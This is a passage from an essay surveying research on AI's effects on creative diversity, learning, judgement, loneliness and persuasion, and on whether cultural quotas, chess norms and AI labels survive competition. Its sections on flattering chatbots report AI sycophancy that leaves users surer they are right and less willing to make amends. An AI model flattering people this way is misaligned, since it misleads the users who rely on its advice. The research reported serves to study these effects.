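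Fashion could also explain why podcasters say "delve" more often. A podcaster may have picked up the word from a colleague who has never used a chatbot, and the colleague may have got it from an article that AI wrote. To separate these routes, researchers would need to follow people whose AI use they knew or had randomly assigned. Some of these words were also becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared.

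Words that AI overuses can also go out of fashion. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" became rarer in the abstracts of scientific papers soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "significant", kept spreading. Resistance to "delve" is an example of what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, and people are much less likely to resist an influence they haven't noticed.

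### When AI adds variety

Not every study finds that AI makes people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of unusual uses for objects. Participants first saw examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both. Their ideas then became examples for later participants in the same condition, so the researchers could observe how a shared pool of ideas developed over time.

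When participants saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas were more varied and their variety grew faster, but individual ideas were no more creative. Seeing a few AI ideas had no clear effect. This may be because ChatGPT suggested uses that earlier participants hadn't thought of, since a group that sees only its own past ideas can also stop finding new ones.

The board game Go provides evidence over a much longer period. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Play had improved little for decades before the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Afterwards, players began to make better moves and to depart from previously recorded games more often, and their new moves also became better.

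This is strong evidence that AI can free experts from decades-old habits. But new moves don't necessarily add variety among today's players. If fifty professionals learned the same new opening from the same program, their play would look novel compared with games from 1990, but their openings would be more alike. Go players also learn whether a new idea works by winning or losing, while novelists get no such clear answer.

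In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee analysed over 4 million works from an art-sharing website. Artists who adopted image generators produced more, and viewers were more likely to mark their work as a favourite. The average work's subject became less novel over time, while the subjects of the most novel works became more so.

### Why the results differ

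Part of the answer is how many people use AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* measures variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B,

where H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the average difference between two works made with it, and B is the average difference between one of each. The terms cover the three kinds of pair a random draw can produce. Suppose H = 0.6, A = 0.2 and B = 0.7, so AI-assisted works are much alike but quite unlike everyone else's:

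| Share of people using AI | Variety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

The first users add a little variety by bringing in ideas that nobody else had. Once most people use the same AI, most works draw on the same narrow range of ideas. In the study, variety also peaked at partial adoption in several cases. This might help explain how AI ideas could add variety in Ashkinaze's groups, which mixed them with human ideas, while making Doshi and Hauser's AI-assisted stories more alike. However, the researchers calculated the effect of adoption by mixing works from separate groups, rather than by observing people decide whether to use AI.

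The effect on variety also depends on what people leave to AI. In one task, the researchers asked why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested, for example, that an artist was erasing an illusion or that aliens were draining the stars' energy. Three sample AI answers all involved dark matter. Variety fell sharply when people copied AI answers. But when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the full group's hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and its stories were only slightly less varied.

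That seems to contradict Dong and Yakura, who found that taking ideas from AI made people's metaphors more alike, while using AI only to help with explanations did not. A metaphor is short and consists almost entirely of its idea, whereas someone who starts a story from an AI idea has several sentences in which to depart from it. The measurements also differ. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in their comparison, the texts of people who had used AI only for explanations also became more alike. Because AI ideas narrow what people say and AI wording narrows how they say it, a study that measures only one of these effects can miss the other.

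Most other evidence supports letting people think of ideas first. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes an experiment modelled on the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest. Captions became less varied when AI helped generate them, but stayed about as varied as those made without AI when people wrote them and AI only helped choose among them.

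Dong and Yakura also found that non-native English speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers' when both groups worked alone. When AI supplied the ideas, the researchers could no longer detect the difference. Letting people work with AI in their first language may help preserve the difference, but the evidence is tentative.

The way people prompt a model can matter as much as the model. The same article describes a study of ideas for reusing waste, in which people told the AI after each answer to tackle a different problem with a different solution. The AI's ideas were about as novel as a human crowd's and still better overall. But prompting this way takes some effort, and people who are happy with the first answer have little reason to ask for a more unusual one.

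Using several models is less work for the user if a company arranges it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* found that variety rose in most settings when a mixture of five models and many personas replaced a single model. The study changed the models and the personas together, so it's hard to say which helped more. Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies are becoming more alike, so if most of the benefit came from using different models, it may shrink.

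Over time, AI could make people's work more alike or more varied. The Chinese students' work stayed more alike weeks after they had stopped using AI. But Go players had years to study why a program chose an unusual move, whereas most participants in writing experiments had only a few minutes with AI's suggestions. None of these experiments followed children who learned to write with AI from the start, and such children would have no earlier style of their own to go back to.

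## Does AI weaken people's judgement, skills and relationships?

AI can also change what individuals believe, what they can do without help and what they expect from their friends. In experiments, people usually learn less from a task when they let AI do it for them, and flattering chatbots make people more certain they are right. The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. Most of the measured effects are small, and most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks.

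### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* looks for such changes in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

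Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub. It might press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, though she doesn't value them more. Or it might draft a letter to the council that misstates her view, which she sends because she is too busy to check it.

The researchers couldn't see people's values or what they did after a conversation, so they mainly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these results. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from none to severe. In a check, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

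| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is the target of a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to tell her what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user has Claude make many decisions across her life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

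The last column covers moderate and severe cases. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. But these can include asking Claude whether to send a message now, which people have always asked their friends.

Most of the risk was in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and later told Claude they regretted it. Anthropic stresses in its own summary of the study that Claude rarely pushed these users in a particular direction. They asked what to do or say, and usually accepted the answer.

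### What users' ratings reward

The researchers also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings.

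A company that trained its models on these ratings would therefore get some warning about regretted messages but almost none about false beliefs. This is also a reason to doubt Davidson's hope that truthful advisers would warn people in time, because someone who believes a flattering adviser may see no reason to look for another.

Companies often train AI with a preference model, which learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they will prefer and then scores new answers during training. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations in which a user invited Claude to take over a judgement or decision. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers. So training with this preference model would not have made Claude much more likely to take over, but it would not have fixed the problem either.

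The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't explain the rise. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

One company's chat logs can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who asks Claude whether his girlfriend is manipulative might otherwise have asked an internet forum and got a worse answer. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who asked for a little more help every week. Claude users may differ from users of other assistants. Claude's developer ran the analysis on data that outsiders can't inspect, though it has published its rating instructions for others to use. The study is good evidence that some people hand over personal decisions, but experiments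 are needed to find out whether this weakens their judgement.

### Learning with AI

A person who can't do something without AI may have lost the skill or never learned it. Most experiments test the second possibility, because they give AI to people who are still learning.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower. It also hadn't been reliably faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The researchers think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

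Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where developers asked for explanations or otherwise kept thinking about the code, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. However, the groups were tiny, and developers who wanted to understand the library may have learned more whatever tools they had.

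Trials with other kinds of learners have found both harm and benefit. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several, including those by Bastani and colleagues (2025), Barcaui (2025), Contractor and Reyes (2026), and Kumar and colleagues (2026).

| Trial | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students | Helped with maths practice without restriction | 17% lower on an exam without AI |
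| The same trial, another group | Gave hints and held back solutions | No detectable difference on the exam |
| Barcaui, 120 people | Helped them study without restriction | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| Contractor and Reyes, 211 people | Answered questions and wrote text on request | 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI |
| Kumar and colleagues, 968 people | Commented on their attempts at empathetic communication | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

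The students in Bastani's trial scored 48% higher in practice with the unrestricted tutor, so they might easily have thought they were learning well. With a version that gave hints, practice scores improved by 127%, and the later loss was no longer detectable. Both versions used GPT-4 with different instructions.

Contractor and Reyes found that participants still had most of their gain a week later. The people who gained most had asked for explanations, while those who had AI write text for them lost the benefit once they no longer had AI. But making people do more of the work doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), students who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who also got direct suggestions.

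### Not practising and losing a skill

People can also do worse without AI simply because they have had less practice. In Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), American adults worked on a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that had been given the answers, so they could get a correct solution by typing one word. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone.

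In the second of the paper's three experiments, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. The gap was larger in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, but that probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak solvers from the comparison group but kept weak solvers who got their answers from the AI.

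The second experiment also showed who did worse:

| How people said they had used the AI | Problems solved alone at the end |
|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% |
| Not at all | 89% |

These groups had done about equally well on an easier test at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the beginning. Everyone received the same pay no matter how many problems they solved.

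The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions. The people who asked for answers missed the practice that the others got, and they may have become used to not trying. They were also more likely to skip a problem at the end. Liu and colleagues report a similar result for reading comprehension in their third experiment, but neither result shows that people lose an established skill or that the effect lasts.

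Records from learning websites cover much longer periods. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on one such site. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did worse on supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones, as you would expect if some were letting AI answer for them.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly. This pattern didn't hold among users linked to two elite competitions, who may have used AI to practise more. The best programmers may also have had better habits before they used AI.

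Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population. The trials measure learning in small groups, and the companies with millions of users don't test what those users can do alone. Many of these studies agree that results depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. An assistant that guides a student without solving the problem seems safer, but most models in *HumanAgencyBench* did poorly at this.

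### Doctors who stopped using AI

The clearest test of whether AI weakens experts' skills would be to give them AI and then take it away. Researchers have come close to this with endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. The drop is large enough to matter to patients, but the two groups of patients may have differed, and the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI.

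A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The figures show how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
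| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant gain or loss in either group once the AI was removed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, especially since three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

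The two studies may both be right. The Polish clinics were still using AI routinely, so their doctors may have looked less carefully when it was off. That would be a change of habit, and perhaps an easy one to reverse. Doctors in Norway lost the AI altogether, which gave them more reason to readjust. The studies also counted different kinds of growths.

Some evidence even suggests that AI can help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better in their later examinations, though they looked back at the records of only six endoscopists.

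Losing a skill doesn't always reduce agency. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. By its definition, they lose power only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. A novelist who forgets long division can still write her books, but if she can no longer draft a chapter without an AI assistant, she has to accept whatever price its developer charges and may find it hard to reject its style.

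### Advice that flatters

Judgement is harder to test than skill with fractions, because people disagree about what good judgement is. Experiments therefore tend to measure narrower things, such as how sure people are that they were right in an argument.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with an AI system. Those given a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those given a non-flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The flattering version was less likely to mention the other person or their view of the quarrel, which may explain part of the effect. The researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation, so some participants may have apologised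 later anyway.

Flattery can also stop people from finding out that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. When AI gave them examples that fitted their own guess, they found the rule less often and became more confident. Even an ordinary GPT model raised confidence slightly. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) similarly reports that a less flattering chatbot corrected novices' wrong beliefs more often than a more flattering one.

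But advice can flatter someone and still improve their decision. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Everyone first said which way they were leaning, then either discussed the decision with AI or decided alone.

The AI flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On questions with a correct answer, it also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI to drive people further apart.

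Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts. A more flattering version of the AI brought people together less, but left them no further apart than deciding alone did. The quarrel experiment compared only two kinds of AI, so it can't show whether flattering AI was worse than no advice. But an AI system can supply facts relevant to an investment decision, whereas it gets only one side of a quarrel.

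The evidence also conflicts on whether users want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering AI, a neutral one and one that challenged them. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them to continue with, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. People may like about as much flattery as current models give them but dislike much more than that.

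### AI that argues for a side

An AI system can also try to change someone's mind on another person's behalf. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. A month later, 36–42% of the conversation's immediate effect remained, so people hadn't just agreed out of politeness.

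*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could secretly and gradually change people's opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had hardly moved. A single open conversation on the same subject shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a related experiment that directed people to discuss another issue, an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations remained after three weeks.

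This eases the fear that an assistant could change its users' politics without their noticing while helping them with other things. It is less reassuring about taste, because every request for a song or a better sentence gives the system a chance to influence what the person likes. Persuading someone also differs from weakening their judgement. A voter who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has used her judgement, whereas one who hears invented facts has had less chance to use it.

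### Friends and chatbots

A chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that loneliness fell after each daily session with a companion chatbot, but over the week it also fell among people who had no chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion chatbot helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week trial in which a chatbot designed to support well-being helped college students.

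Human contact may help even more. The same review describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen student or other peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which probably gave them an advantage, but people who text each other have usually met.

Trials over several weeks have mostly found little average effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had some people talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day and others play word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they judged their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish to connect with others at the end of the first and second weeks, which talking to the chatbot may have prompted.

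*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of several kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used their chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with real people. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so the heavy users may have ended up lonelier anyway, although the analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start. The kinds of chatbot and conversation, which the researchers did assign, had no significant effect, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026).

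*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. Lonely people could turn to a chatbot and then see even less of their friends, creating a vicious circle. Separating these two effects would require a trial that changed how much people used AI.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared 306 people who gave up AI for two weeks with 319 who kept using it. Those who stopped became slightly less lonely and spent more time interacting with others. This is stronger evidence of causation than the finding about heavy users, but the participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. They also gave up every kind of AI, so part of the effect could come from asking colleagues instead of AI for help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

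Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether AI changes what people expect from each other. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned AI or discussed personal problems with one of three AI versions in 12 conversations over three weeks. People with a flattering AI became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56% of the time.

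They didn't spend less time with others, but they had become nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a flattering AI expected that getting a friend or relative to understand them would take more effort. That might make someone put off a difficult conversation, though the researchers didn't follow people to see if it did.

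### When the system did what the user asked

Better alignment could prevent some of these harms, but others occurred when the system did what it was asked. In those cases, protecting agency is a different aim from intent alignment.

| Case | What the user wanted | Did the system provide it? | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions with an AI assistant | The answer | Yes | Solved fewer problems alone |
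| Messages that Claude drafted | Words to send | Yes | Some users regretted sending them |
| Advice about a quarrel | An honest opinion, or support | Unclear | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| A story of persecution | The truth, or confirmation | Unclear | Some users acted on false beliefs |
| Covert political persuasion | Help with other things | It also served someone else's aim | Views hardly changed |

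The fractions trial is the clearest example of AI reducing people's agency. The assistant was accurate, and it gave participants what they wanted, since they were paid a fixed sum to finish a dull task. But they were then less able to do the next problem without it. This loss of agency is very small, since they could presumably catch up with an hour's practice. A student who relied on AI in the same way through years of school might leave with far fewer jobs and subjects open to her, but no trial has lasted long enough to test that.

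A defender of intent alignment could reply that the student wanted to learn, so an assistant that gave her the answers did not follow her intent. That holds for the pupils in Bastani's trial, who had an exam coming and were better served by the tutor that gave hints. But the assistant then has to choose between her wish to learn and her request for the answers, as it had to choose when the novelist begged for the chapter she had told it not to write.

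The regretted messages are closer to what most people mean by a loss of agency, because users felt that the words weren't their own. But they are weaker evidence, because we can't tell from the logs whether users would have written something worse without AI. The messages also affected the partners or parents who received them.

Flattery is harder to classify. Someone who asks an AI system whether she was wrong in a quarrel with a friend may want to know, in which case a flattering answer fails her. If she wants comfort, a flattering answer gives her what she asked for, but she may be less likely to repair the friendship. Developers could reduce the first problem by training models to be honest. The second would remain unless models sometimes gave people less comfort than they asked for.

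Both the trials and the chat logs show that people often hand over work or decisions willingly. In the trials, people who asked AI for finished answers usually kept less ability than those who used it to help them think. The studies don't show that ordinary use leaves most people less able to run their lives. They are also poor at detecting the change that worries Kulveit and Sahoo most, because a woman whose values had shifted along with Claude's advice wouldn't regret the message she sent and would probably give the conversation a thumbs up.

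## Do legal, social and technical protections hold up under competition?

Protecting agency and culture usually means that somebody gives something up. A studio pays an actor when a synthetic performer would be cheaper, or a chatbot company gives up some of its users' time. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit gives up, the greater the reward for getting round it. Countries with strict limits might also fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those where people have the least influence.

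Davidson is more hopeful. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that governments can regulate the companies, and that truthful AI could help these states and companies negotiate. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because cheating can hurt the cheater later.

Suppose two companies sell chatbots to teenagers and agree to limit late-night use. Each earns $3 million a month if both keep the limit and $1 million if neither does. A company that drops it alone earns $5 million. If its rival notices after a month and drops the limit too, the first company has gained $2 million, but it then earns $2 million a month less than if both had kept the limit. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first company gains $24 million, and it takes another year of lower earnings to cancel that out,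 so a start-up that might not last two years would be tempted to drop the limit.

Cooperation therefore depends on how quickly cheating is detected and how many companies could cheat. Davidson's hope is reasonable for a handful of governments and large developers. But in his own counterargument, he imagines about 20 leading developers and hundreds of firms adapting their models for customers, some selling subtly addictive products. The market for songs and companions looks more like this second scenario.

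### French songs on French radio

Cultural quotas provide a long record of how companies respond to a law that may lose them customers. Since 1994, France has required radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, usually 35% or 40%. In *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, Kyle and Niu (2017) examined 11.5 million plays on 34 stations between 2013 and 2016. Stations played about 1.5 minutes more French music per quarter of an hour when the quota applied than when it didn't, a large difference given the average of 3.1 minutes. Most stations still fell short of full compliance, and the sanctions were mild.

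Stations also moved French songs to times when fewer people were listening. As audiences grew, they cut French music by about 10% and English-language music by only about 3%. Suppose, as an exaggerated example, that a station has 100,000 listeners for eight hours and 400,000 for two. If it plays 45% French music in the quiet hours and 20% in the busy ones, it meets a 40% quota, but French songs make up only 32.5% of what people hear. Public stations, which depend less on advertising, reached more listeners with French music than an evenly applied quota would have.

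The quota did less for variety. The Independent, citing the culture ministry, reported in 2016 that ten songs made up 74% of the French music on the station NRJ.

The radio quota does not apply to streaming services. *A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) compared streams and downloads in France in 2017. French music had a larger share than American music among the most popular songs in both. Outside the charts, American songs did better on streaming than in downloads. For American songs over ten years old, market share relative to French songs was 34% higher on streaming. Data from 5,500 subscribers suggested that automated recommendations were part of the reason.

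Radio companies use this gap to argue against the quota. The online magazine Frenchly quotes an executive at NRJ's parent company who wanted France to repeal the quota because streaming services faced no such constraint. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of pressure, but the quota has survived it for decades.

### Quota quickies in South Korea

South Korea fared worse. From 1966 the government allowed one foreign film into cinemas for every three Korean ones. In *The effects of protection in cultural industries*, Parc (2016) finds that cinemas kept to the ratio but foreign films still drew an average of 62% of admissions between 1965 and 1986. Producers made cheap "quota quickies" to earn the right to import a Hollywood hit. Exports of Korean films fell from almost 80 a year in the 1970s to 17 a year in the early 1980s.

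South Korea abolished its film import quota in 1986 and relied instead on a screen quota, which required cinemas to show Korean films on 146 days a year. Korean films became very popular in the late 1990s, but Parc credits competition and business reforms more than the quota. South Korea also became a democracy in 1987 and later ended film censorship, so competition and business reforms may not fully explain the films' popularity.

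*Release Pattern of Foreign Movies and Regulatory Effects of Screen Quota* provides a cleaner test by comparing cinemas that had already met their quota with cinemas that hadn't, at the same point in time. Between 1993 and 1998, when the Korean film industry was weak, cinemas that hadn't met the quota showed more Korean films. Between 2001 and 2004 there was no detectable difference, presumably because cinemas wanted to show Korean films anyway. The quota didn't increase the variety of Korean films in either period. *The Effect of the Korean Screen Quota System on Box Office Performance* found that budgets, reviews and the number of screens helped Korean films at the box office, but the quota did not.

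A screen quota may therefore keep an industry visible through bad years without making its films better or more varied. Korean films lost audience share for a few years after the government halved the quota in 2006, but they still averaged 54% of the market over the decade Parc examined.

AI could make token compliance much cheaper. The French rule depends on the language of the lyrics, so a station could presumably fill its quiet hours with machine-made songs in French. A quota that protected human authorship would need a definition of human work and a way to check it. Cheats would also have more to gain than the makers of quota quickies did, because they wouldn't have to pay a crew.

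### Trade pressure and the 2005 convention

The Korean government halved the screen quota during trade talks with the United States. UNESCO's member states had tried to protect such policies nine months earlier, when they adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions by 148 votes to 2. It affirms that states may support their own culture, including through quotas and subsidies. But the United States voted against it and has not joined. The convention also leaves countries' duties under other treaties unchanged, and its dispute procedure ends in a recommendation that nobody can enforce.

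Canada has championed the convention and had radio quotas since the 1970s. Its stations seem to have responded much as French ones did. A 2015 study by Nielsen BDS for the broadcasting regulator found that French-language music got its lowest share of airtime during the morning and afternoon commutes. Canadian music also remains fairly weak on streaming services at home, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada an unsung heavyweight of global music*.

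A 2023 law was meant to extend the system to streaming. It let the regulator collect money from companies such as Netflix for Canadian productions, and required them to make Canadian work easy to find ("discoverability"). Geist (2026), in *Culture Off the Table*, describes how the government gave up the payments under American trade pressure but refused to give up discoverability. Trade talks collapsed in August 2026, and the United States imposed 50% tariffs on billions of dollars of Canadian goods. The dispute over culture was one of several reasons.

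The regulator then went ahead with the discoverability rules (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). By November, an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple had raised those rules with American trade negotiators (Collins, 2026, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*). That month the culture minister insisted that streaming companies would eventually pay but gave no date, while the budget set aside $600 million of public money for news and culture (Van Dyk, 2026, *Culture minister insists Canada will eventually force streaming giants to pay*).

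Canada's case offers evidence both for and against protections holding up under competition. The convention didn't protect the payments, and foreign companies used trade policy to avoid them. But the government kept the rule it cared about most, at a high price, and replaced some of the lost money with taxes. A poorer country might have been unable to do either.

### Why chess survived

Chess is the best-known example of people carrying on after machines surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best chess programs, or engines, now have ratings roughly 800 points above the best person's. The standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score per game of

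1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

which for a gap of 800 is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. People and engines have separate rating lists, so this is only a rough guide. Yet the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, and people still follow the world championship.

In chess, the protection is mainly a norm. Players and spectators want a contest between people and regard help from an engine as cheating. Rules and detection support the norm. Organisers search players, and websites compare players' moves with an engine's. In 2019 officials caught a grandmaster using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg, and the international federation banned him for six years.

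Correspondence chess shows what can happen when nobody can enforce a ban on chess engines. Players have days to think about each move and send it from home. Their international federation allows engines, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw.

A novelist is in a similar position to a correspondence chess player. She works alone for months, and there is no best next sentence to compare hers with. Her readers may also care more about the story than about who wrote it, whereas most chess spectators have little interest in games between two engines. Concerts and plays are closer to tournament chess because the audience can watch people perform. Chess is also a hobby for nearly all its players, so its survival is weak evidence about whether people can earn a living from work that machines do better.

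Chess engines help everyone prepare the same openings, so some tournaments protect variety by shuffling the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting positions. Writers' workshops could do something similar by setting an unfamiliar form or subject on the day, but a publisher can't easily impose such a change on the whole market for novels.

### Labels, detectors and promises

Detection works much less well outside chess. In March 2026 the publication Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on five platforms that had promised to label AI content.

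| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit five months earlier. The test was also easy, because well-known companies made the tools and nobody was trying to hide anything. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, one cause of failure is that Meta's image generator stores the record that an image is artificial in a part of the file that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube don't check. Viewers then see no label, even though each company can say it has done something about labelling.

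These promises were largely voluntary. Google, OpenAI and other companies had pledged during the Biden administration to develop ways to tell users when content is AI-generated, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The audit came before the EU's labelling duties took effect in August 2026, so it can't show whether legal duties work better.

Platforms have acted more firmly where AI content threatens their own business. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026, and that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in one of its feeds in August. Viewers who tire of such videos may leave, so a platform that limits them can protect both human work and its own income. Platforms have less reason to act against AI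 content that keeps people watching.

Detectors could fill some of the gaps that labels leave. They generally do well on unaltered text or music from systems they were trained to recognise, and worse when someone has edited the output or used a newer system. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those. A music service can still use a detector to keep most mass-produced tracks out of its recommendations, because a few mistakes matter little among thousands of uploads. Ending a writer's contract because of a detector's result is much riskier.

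### A companion chatbot for teenagers

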